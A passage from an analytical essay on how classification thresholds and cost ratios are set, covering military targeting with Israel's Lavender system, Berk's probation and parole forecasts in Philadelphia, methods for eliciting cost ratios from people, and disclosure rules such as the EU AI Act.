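Suppose a soldier counts a civilian's death as a harm of 1 and a fighter's death as no harm, and expects each fighter left alone to kill V people. If no bystanders are at risk, k is V and the expected-cost threshold is 1/(1 + V). The table also shows the threshold for someone who thinks killing is five times as bad as letting somebody die.

| Lives saved by killing a fighter (V) | Threshold if killing and letting die are equally bad | Threshold if killing is five times as bad |
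|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 9 | 10% | 36% |
| 99 | 1% | 5% |

When the stakes are high, both columns allow a soldier to kill somebody who is probably a civilian. Because of this implication, Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty depends only on military and humanitarian harms. Haque instead proposes a fixed minimum, under which a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty varies with the harm an error would do, but killing a civilian counts for more than failing to save one. Except in rare cases, a person who poses no immediate threat is a lawful target only if there is conclusive reason to believe they are a combatant.

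This sets the same kind of floor as a right not to be punished on weak evidence. It would replace every figure under about 50% in the table.

Haque holds that a reasonable belief also needs evidence of some weight, not just a favourable probability. If all a soldier knows about a man is that nine in ten men in his village are fighters, the probability that the man is a fighter is 90%. But many people would deny that the soldier is justified in believing that this particular man is one. A Lavender score would draw on more than the man's address, but an officer who never sees what produced the score is in much the same position as the soldier. One of +972's sources summed up the army's attitude as "you know that statistically it's fine".

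Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, accepts a minimum threshold for attacking but replaces belief with a preponderance of the evidence, because beliefs are hard to define and harder to police, and a soldier may hold one for bad reasons. Ferzan also argues that the minimum already reflects the difference between killing and letting die, so using that difference again to justify a higher threshold counts it twice. Even if it doesn't, Ferzan argues, the difference deserves little weight when soldiers have special duties to protect each other. Ferzan's standard is easier to apply to a classifier than Haque's because it is a probability. It is also lower, and if an army attacked everyone whose probability of being a fighter was just above 50%, about half of the people it killed in that group would be civilians.

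A fixed threshold gives different results depending on whether it is applied to single strikes or to a whole campaign. Suppose killing is permissible at 95% certainty that the target is not a civilian. If 100 strikes each just meet that standard, the chance that at least one target is a civilian is over 99%. The campaign is therefore permissible if the standard applies to each strike, but no large campaign is permissible if it applies to the campaign as a whole. The expected-cost rule avoids this problem because the expected costs of the strikes add up to the expected cost of the campaign.

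Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, concludes that a fixed standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles. Lazar thinks that people who believe in duties and rights should instead build them into decision theory, as extra weight on some harms. *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) suggests one such weight, arguing that killing an innocent person is worse when the killer thought the person more likely to be innocent. The harm of a false alarm then grows with the soldier's doubt about the target. If it rose steadily from 1, when the soldier is nearly certain of the target, to 10, when the soldier is sure the person is a civilian, the threshold for a V of 9 would be 41% instead of 10%.

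This comes close to Haque's minimum without a fixed rule, but only because of the weights. At a V of 99, the threshold would still be about 9%. Someone who is certain that killing a probable civilian is wrong, whatever the stakes, needs Haque's minimum or Ferzan's.

### The lives lost to misses

The argument against high thresholds is that they also lead to deaths. If V is 9, a soldier who spares a person with a 90% chance of being a fighter avoids 0.1 civilian deaths on average and allows 8.1 other deaths. The people who die because of a miss may also be civilians, and they have as much right to live as the person spared. Haque accepts that these deaths matter once the minimum level of certainty is met. A reasonable belief may be enough to attack an insurgent leader if there is no chance to learn more, while attacking someone who does minor office work for an armed group might require near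 certainty.

But V measures how much better attacking now is than the best alternative, which is often to wait, keep watching or attempt a capture. There may be no alternative when a gunman is firing, but V may be well below 1 for a junior militant asleep at home. The officers' remarks suggest that the army did not value these targets highly. Three said that it used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones for more important people. (The IDF says that most of its munitions in the war were precision-guided, and that its pilots can also drop unguided bombs precisely.) B. also expected the bereaved families to make it easier for Hamas to recruit in ten years, which would reduce V further.

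### Bystanders and proportionality

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians nearby is excessive compared with the military advantage. This is usually treated as a separate question from identification, but bystanders also change the threshold. If a strike would kill C bystanders whoever the target is, a false alarm costs 1 + C lives, and killing a real fighter saves only V − C. With killing and letting die counted equally, the threshold becomes

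t = (1 + C) / (1 + V)

If V is 9, the threshold is 10% with no bystanders, 50% with four, and 100% with nine. With more than nine bystanders, even certainty would not justify the strike.

Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The army replied that it assesses every target individually and doesn't attack when the expected harm is excessive. At the limits the sources described, the number of permitted bystander deaths matters far more than the classifier's precision. If a strike killed 15 bystanders and the target was 90% likely to be a militant, the strike would save lives overall only if killing that militant saved about 17 people. If the target was certain to be a militant, the figure would be 15. In 100 strikes at 90% precision, about ten targets would be misidentified and 1,500 bystanders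 would die.

Armies set numerical limits on how many bystanders a strike may be expected to kill, even though the law doesn't specify a number. General Peter Gersten, who helped run the American campaign against the Islamic State, said that the limit was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. An army that sets such limits could also specify how sure it must be that the target is the right person.

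### Who moved the threshold

British and American military manuals leave the judgment about doubt to commanders and others who plan or carry out attacks, based on the information they have. With a scoring system, some of that judgment happens earlier. According to Opinio Juris, newspapers' sources say that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, set Lavender's classifiers and "tweaked" the search to include more people in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris adds that outsiders don't know what the settings were. Unless told, a commander who received a name would not have known whether it would have been on the list the day before.

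According to B., the threshold was lowered because targets were short and superiors shouted for more. Neither reason makes killing a civilian less bad or sparing a militant more dangerous. A hospital makes the same mistake, with much less harm, when it fills its spare places with low-risk patients.

Another officer described adding about 1,200 people, without asking anyone, to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," the officer told +972, adding that such decisions "were not made at high levels".

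## Who should set the cost ratio, and how

Being able to change a threshold doesn't give anyone the right to decide how much risk other people should bear. Whoever sets a cost ratio ought to know what each error does to people, answer to somebody for the results, have some form of consent from those at risk, and treat similar cases alike. No single candidate does well on all four requirements.

### The candidates

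Developers and vendors often set the ratio by default, because many customers never change the threshold that comes with the software. Vendors understand the software's scores better than anyone, and using the same threshold everywhere treats people alike. But a vendor can't know what each customer will do after a flag. A false alert that makes a guard look at a screen does far less harm than one that brings armed police, so the two uses need different ratios. A vendor's interests also differ from the public's. One missed gun at a school could ruin a gun detector's reputation, while pupils bear most of the harm of false alarms.

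Operators, such as hospitals, police forces and probation departments, see what happens after a flag and can react when that changes. But they often feel one error more than the other. In 2008, after parolees shot dead two police officers, the governor of Pennsylvania ordered a review of the state's prisons and parole board (Berk 2016, *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*). Needlessly keeping a prisoner inside could hardly have prompted a review, because nobody can show that the prisoner would have been harmless outside. The Penn Gazette also describes misses as putting pressure on decision-makers. Suppose the right value of k is 10, but an official feels the full harm of a miss and only a fifth of the harm of a false alarm. The official will act as if k were 50, and the threshold will fall from 9% to 2%.

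British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches, then reversed the increase under pressure from forces that had lost leads. But users can also push for fewer alarms at the risk of more missed cases, as when nurses' complaints led a hospital to switch off its sepsis alerts.

Professional bodies can pool evidence from many hospitals, and their guidelines stop a patient's treatment from depending on which doctor is on duty. But doctors are mainly experts in how likely each outcome is, not in how much a patient should mind an unnecessary biopsy. A guideline also doesn't prove that anyone weighed the harms, as the 1.66% threshold for tamoxifen shows.

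Legislatures and regulators have the best claim to set the cost ratio where the state uses force, because people can't opt out. Voters can remove legislators, and a law can fix the rule before anyone knows whom it will affect. However, one ratio could not suit both shoplifting and murder, and a legislator who names any number admits that some innocent people will suffer. Officials may also ignore the rule. Garrett and Monahan observe in *Judging Risk* that decision-makers often fail to use risk assessment tools consistently.

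Courts give reasons and hear from the people affected, but the cases that reach them are a skewed sample. A student whom police handcuffed because of a false alarm knows whom to sue, while someone attacked by a person the software cleared may never learn that software was involved. Courts also rely on others to apply the standards they set. *Error Aversions and Due Process*, a law review article, reports that many jurors are not inclined to hold the state to its high burden of proof. It recommends protections that don't depend on jurors, such as stricter screening of cases before trial.

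The people who bear the errors have the strongest consent-based claim to set the cost ratio. But in bail decisions and police searches, false alarms and misses harm different people, so no individual can choose for the rest. A majority who never expect to be flagged might also vote for a very low threshold at a minority's expense.

### The ratios that Berk's officials chose

Richard Berk, a criminologist and statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, has asked criminal justice officials for a cost ratio before building forecasts for them. The best-documented example is in Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people, typically 150 to 200 per officer. In 2005 the department asked for a way to identify those likely to kill, so that it could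 give them closer supervision and more help. A positive case was someone charged with murder or attempted murder within two years.

In several conversations, the department's administrators described misses as very serious and false alarms as not especially troubling, since extra services might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

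The researchers used a random forest, in which each decision tree learns from its own random sample of past cases. To build the ratio into training, they sampled positive and negative cases separately and changed how many of each went to every tree, much like the rebalancing described earlier. They adjusted these numbers by trial and error until false alarms outnumbered misses by about ten to one. Ratios between 7 and 12 gave similar enough results that nobody at the department objected.

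On 33,190 test cases, the forecasts produced these results.

| | Not charged | Charged |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 30,652 | 198 |
| Flagged | 2,193 | 147 |

About 6% of the flagged people faced a charge, roughly six times the overall rate. The administrators had compared harms, but Berk and colleagues reproduced their number as a ratio of error counts, the same mistake DeKay found in readings of Blackstone.

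Seed (2009) made this objection in *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*. At a ratio of 10, the department should flag people whose risk is at least 9.1%. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 10, the total harm of the forecasts is 2,193 + 10 × 198, or 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 people, for a total of 3,450. By the administrators' ratio, the department would have done better without the forecasts. They are worth using only if the ratio, k, is above about 15.

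Seed suggests that a ratio of 10 may simply have been too low, which seems plausible. If a false alarm mostly means extra help, a ratio of 50 or 100 would be easy to defend for murder. But in that case, the administrators gave a number that did not match what they thought.

A ratio chosen for one purpose can also end up being used for another. Philadelphia's judges asked for the same forecasts to help them decide on bail. A false alarm there could put a harmless person in jail, so the judges would need a much lower k.

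*Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) reports that when the department began to score every new case, it widened the positive class to include robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes. Its leaders first chose a ratio of 10 again, but the resulting model flagged far more people than staff could supervise. This isn't surprising, because 9.7% of the cases studied led to a serious offence, so the average risk was already above the 9.1% threshold that a ratio of 10 implies.

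The department could handle about 15% of its cases as high risk, so the researchers built more models until one fit that limit. The version installed in 2011 produced 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses in the data used to build it. Barnes and Hyatt divide the first number by the second and report that the department deemed a miss about 2.6 times as costly as a false alarm. Again, this figure is a ratio of errors, and it had fallen from 10 because of staffing, not because anyone had come to think serious crimes were less harmful.

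Related forecasting projects used different ratios. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats false alarms as the worse error. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Berk and Elzarka, 2019), officials responsible for arraignments, the first hearings after an arrest, chose equal weights for the two errors for the time being. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses a ratio of 8 to 1 as an illustration.

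| What is being forecast | Stated k | Where the ratio came from |
|---|---|---|
| Murder or attempted murder | 10 | Probation administrators |
| A serious offence | 10, later "2.6" | Probation leaders, then staffing limits |
| Missing a court date | 1/2 | Researchers, as broadly what officials preferred |
| Re-arrest after arraignment | 1 | Arraignment officials, provisionally |
| Violent crime after release | 8 | Researchers, as fitting many officials' priorities |

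Some of this variation makes sense, since missing a court date does less harm than murder. The difference between 1 and 8 for people released after arrest is harder to explain by the harms alone.

The forecasts may well have done some good. In Berk's study of the Pennsylvania parole board, the odds of a re-arrest for violence, relative to no arrest, fell by about a third after board members began to receive forecasts, while the share of inmates released fell only from 62% to 58% in the early months. Because the study compares two periods, other changes at the board might explain part of the improvement. Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016), in *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, project that magistrates could cut re-arrests from about 20% to 10% by releasing only people with a favourable forecast. Their synopsis doesn't give the number of harmless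 people the magistrates would have to detain to achieve this.

The most serious criticism of all these exercises is that defendants and people on probation had no say. Philadelphia's administrators thought of a false alarm mainly as wasted services. Someone on probation might think of the extra appointments, because missing one can break a condition of probation and lead to prison. According to an article reproduced in Schneier's *Forecasting Murderers* (2006), the public should decide how many false alarms are acceptable. The National Institute of Corrections' *Black Box Justice* (2017) reports that Berk has also warned that citizens must decide where justice lies. In practice, officials chose the ratios. When 575 Americans chose ratios in a later survey experiment, they generally preferred extra false alarms to extra misses, but accepted fewer false alarms than existing tools produce.

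### How to ask people for a ratio

The simplest method, used in Philadelphia, is to ask directly how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) begins with this method and cites estimates for auditors who try to predict bankruptcies. One estimate put k at about 35, and another put it between 10 and 50.

People asked directly for the cost ratio may confuse the harm of an error with the number of errors. An interviewer can avoid this by describing people at the threshold, for example, "Here are 11 people with the same score, and one of them will commit a serious assault. Would you put all 11 under close supervision?" The interviewer makes the group larger until the respondent is unsure, and k is the size of that group minus one.

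The question must also describe how well the follow-up works. Wheeler, in *How wide to make the net in actuarial tools*, calculates that reviewing the 1,000 highest-scoring people in one dataset is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 32⅓ times as bad as a false alarm. Wheeler notes that prison almost entirely prevents violence by the person inside, while police interventions can't be as successful. If a police visit prevented a quarter of the assaults that prison would, failing to make the visit would do a quarter as much harm as failing to imprison.

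A standard gamble measures each harm against a risk of death. The interviewer describes an outcome, such as an unnecessary biopsy, and asks whether the respondent would rather have it for certain or take a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the respondent has no preference between the two. That chance is the harm of the outcome, on a scale where death is 1.

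Suppose a patient's answers are 0.1% for an unnecessary biopsy, 12% for a cancer that doctors find early and 30% for one they miss. The harm of a miss is the difference between the last two, or 18%, so k is 18/0.1, or 180. If the patient had said 0.2% for the biopsy, k would be 90. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk, so the method is weak when one error is much milder than the other. People also tend to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which can distort the answers.

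Discrete-choice surveys never ask for a number. Respondents choose between pairs of programmes, such as one with 10 misses and 990 false alarms and another with 30 misses and 198 false alarms. After many such choices, a researcher fits a model in which the value of a programme is

V = −a × misses − b × false alarms

and the chance of choosing programme 1 over programme 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(V₂ − V₁))

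The cost ratio, k, is a/b. For example, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.01, k is 20, and the model predicts that 98% of respondents would choose the second programme in this pair.

Boone and colleagues (2013) used a simple version to ask 75 patients and 50 health professionals about scans for bowel cancer. Respondents chose between a standard scan and one that found 10 percentage points more of the cancers but raised more false alarms. The median respondent accepted a 45-point rise in the false alarm rate. At the assumed prevalence of 0.2%, that is about 2,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found. Patients accepted about 4,250 and professionals about 1,250. A quarter of respondents never switched from their preferred scan, whatever the rates, so their answers don't give an exact ratio.

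For polyps, growths that may later become cancers, the median was only six false alarms per extra case. Polyps are less dangerous than cancer, but they were also far more common in the survey, at 25%. Respondents accepted three times as large a percentage-point rise in false alarms for cancer as for polyps, but this works out to 375 times as many false alarms per extra case found. If respondents were thinking mainly in percentages, these ratios exaggerate the difference in how they felt about the two conditions.

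Lombardo and colleagues propose another method for people who can't state a ratio, which is to rank a few imaginary classifiers. In their example, 5% of cases are positive, and a bad classifier gets 60% of a group wrong. The table applies this example to 1,000 people. It lists the classifiers from worst to best, in the order that Lombardo and colleagues suggest for a service that can't respond to many flags.

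| Imaginary classifier | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Bad with both groups | 30 | 570 | 570 + 30k |
| Flags nobody | 50 | 0 | 50k |
| Bad with negatives only | 0 | 570 | 570 |
| Bad with positives only | 30 | 0 | 30k |

Ranking flagging nobody as worse than a classifier that is bad with negatives implies that 50k is more than 570, so k is above 11.4. Ranking flagging everyone as worse than a classifier that is bad with both groups implies that 950 is more than 570 + 30k, so k is below 12.7. The other comparisons don't narrow the range any further, so the full ranking puts k between 11.4 and 12.7.

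That range is less precise than it looks. If the bad classifiers were wrong half the time, k would be between 9.5 and 19 for the same ranking. Lombardo and colleagues recommend an error share between 50% and 75%, but above about 62% no value of k fits this ranking. An interviewer could repeat the exercise with a different share to test whether the respondent's answers are consistent.

A citizens' panel adds time and discussion to any of these methods. Organisers could choose members by lottery, with extra places for groups whom the system flags often and for victims of the crimes it is meant to prevent. Members would hear from someone harmed by a false alarm and someone harmed by a missed case, and would give their ratios privately before and after discussion. Public involvement may make people more willing to accept risk tools in bail decisions, according to Palo Alto University's *Bail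 reform*. But panels tend to produce principles rather than numbers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council, a panel of 50 members of the British public, called for new laws, independent oversight and minimum standards for technologies such as facial recognition, but did not say how many false alarms would be too many.

Panels that do produce numbers need a way to combine them. Suppose three members give ratios of 1, 9 and 99. The average ratio is about 36, which gives a threshold of 2.7%. But the members' individual thresholds are 50%, 10% and 1%, and these average about 20%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4. The median gives the same result either way, a ratio of 9 and a threshold of 10%. However, it ignores how strongly the other members feel and gives no extra weight to members who are more likely to suffer an error.

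### How stable the answers are

Philadelphia's officials lowered their cost ratio from 10 to 2.6 once they saw how many people a model would flag. In the survey of 575 Americans, respondents' answers varied with the severity of the offence, as they should. They also varied with how comfortable respondents were with numbers, which suggests that the questions partly measured skill with arithmetic.

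People's answers also depend on how a question describes the errors. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that many people consider controlling crime at least as important as avoiding wrongful convictions. Yet in three experiments with 2,492 people, support for "proxy" crimes, which ban one act to catch people guilty of another, depended mainly on how many innocent people the law would catch. These results may be compatible, since the studies concern different decisions, but a ratio from one should not be used for the other.

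All of this is a reason to ask for the cost ratio in more than one way and report the range of answers. Asking is still worthwhile, because even an unstable answer has more support than a default ratio of 1.

### When a range is enough

Suppose a panel for the running example of 10,000 people agrees only that k is between 5 and 20. The table gives the total harm in units of one false alarm. The third column uses the threshold for k = 10, about 9%, and assumes the scores follow the bell curves described earlier.

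| True k | Best possible threshold | Threshold for k = 10 | Threshold B | Threshold A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 298 | 321 | 348 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 496 | 496 | 498 | 1,090 |
| 20 | 792 | 845 | 798 | 1,190 |

Threshold B is better than threshold A throughout the range, so members who disagree about k by a factor of four can still agree to reject A. If they compromise on a k of 10, the harm is never more than about 8% above the lowest possible, so a long argument about the exact value of k would achieve little.

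If the same panel's range were 20 to 80, it could not choose between A and B, because the two are equally good at 39.6, which is inside that range. It would then be worth questioning the panel further and testing thresholds between A and B.

### What the law requires people to disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules on accuracy. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, hiring, lending and medicine. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. Their technical documentation must explain the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise, and any trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's requirements.

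A regulator could ask about the cost ratio under that last heading, but the Act doesn't require providers to state one or say who chose it. The documentation goes to the authorities, not to the public. A provider that declares only an overall accuracy figure would hide the ratio, as described earlier. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a provider's deadline depends on that amendment.

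The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that data protection law lets people demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit check used their data. The case concerned an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after such a check. The court suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might help. That could show them how close they were to the threshold, but it wouldn't explain why the threshold was set there.

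Other laws also don't address the cost ratio directly. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. For a tool that scores candidates, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median, whatever threshold the employer uses. Idaho opens the records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection and bars developers from withholding them as trade secrets. This would expose a written cost ratio, but the law doesn't require one. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a government policy for central departments, perhaps comes closest to identifying who chose the ratio. Departments are asked to name the senior official responsible for a tool, but that official may not have chosen the threshold.

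### A usable threshold record

An agency could fill this gap with a short document for each threshold it uses. The table shows what Philadelphia's document might have contained for its first murder forecasts, based on the 2009 paper and Seed's criticism.

| Entry | Philadelphia's murder forecasts |
|---|---|
| What happens after a flag | A special unit with caseloads under 20 and extra services |
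| What counts as positive | A charge of murder or attempted murder within two years |
| Who gave the ratio, and how | Department administrators, in several conversations |
| Who did not take part | People on probation, victims' families |
| Intended ratio | 10, with 7 to 12 also tried |
| Ratio needed to justify the forecasts | At least 15 |
| Errors in testing | 2,193 false alarms and 198 misses in 33,190 cases |
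| Errors by group | None reported |
| Date or event that triggers a review | None stated |

Listing the intended ratio beside the one needed to justify the forecasts would have revealed the mismatch before anyone used the forecasts. Judges would have learned from the first entry that nobody had chosen this ratio for bail. If staffing limits the number of flags, the record should also give the ratio that the agency would use with enough staff. Otherwise, readers can mistake a ratio set by the budget, such as 2.6, for a moral judgment.

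Errors within each group matter because an overall ratio can hide opposite patterns. In one example from *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), researchers tuned a model separately for Black and White offenders so that its forecasts would be equally reliable for both. It then made 4.2 false alarms for every miss among Black offenders, and 3.1 misses for every false alarm among White offenders. These ratios compare error counts, so they don't prove that the researchers valued the groups differently, but the people affected would surely want an explanation.

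The record should also include results at other thresholds. In *Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, Wheeler recommends a graph that shows the effect of each possible threshold on crime, with the number of people detained along the bottom. Agencies would publish the graph when they set the threshold and check it against results later. For each later change, the record should give the date, the reason and the name of whoever approved it. If the Israeli army had kept such a log, it would show who lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short.

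Some agencies will object that publishing a threshold helps people evade it. The objection is fair for payment fraud, where a criminal can send many small transactions and see which ones the bank blocks, but much weaker for cancer screening or a probation forecast. Where it is fair, the agency could give the exact threshold only to an auditor and still publish the ratio, the error counts and the name of the person responsible.

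A harder problem is that critics can quote a written ratio after a tragedy. An official who has signed a statement that one murder is as bad as 50 needless periods of supervision may regret it when a murder happens. Fear of that could push officials towards very low thresholds, which is the same bias that makes operators doubtful judges of the ratio. It would help if a legislature or public panel approved a range of ratios beforehand, so that the official could show that the chosen ratio was within it.
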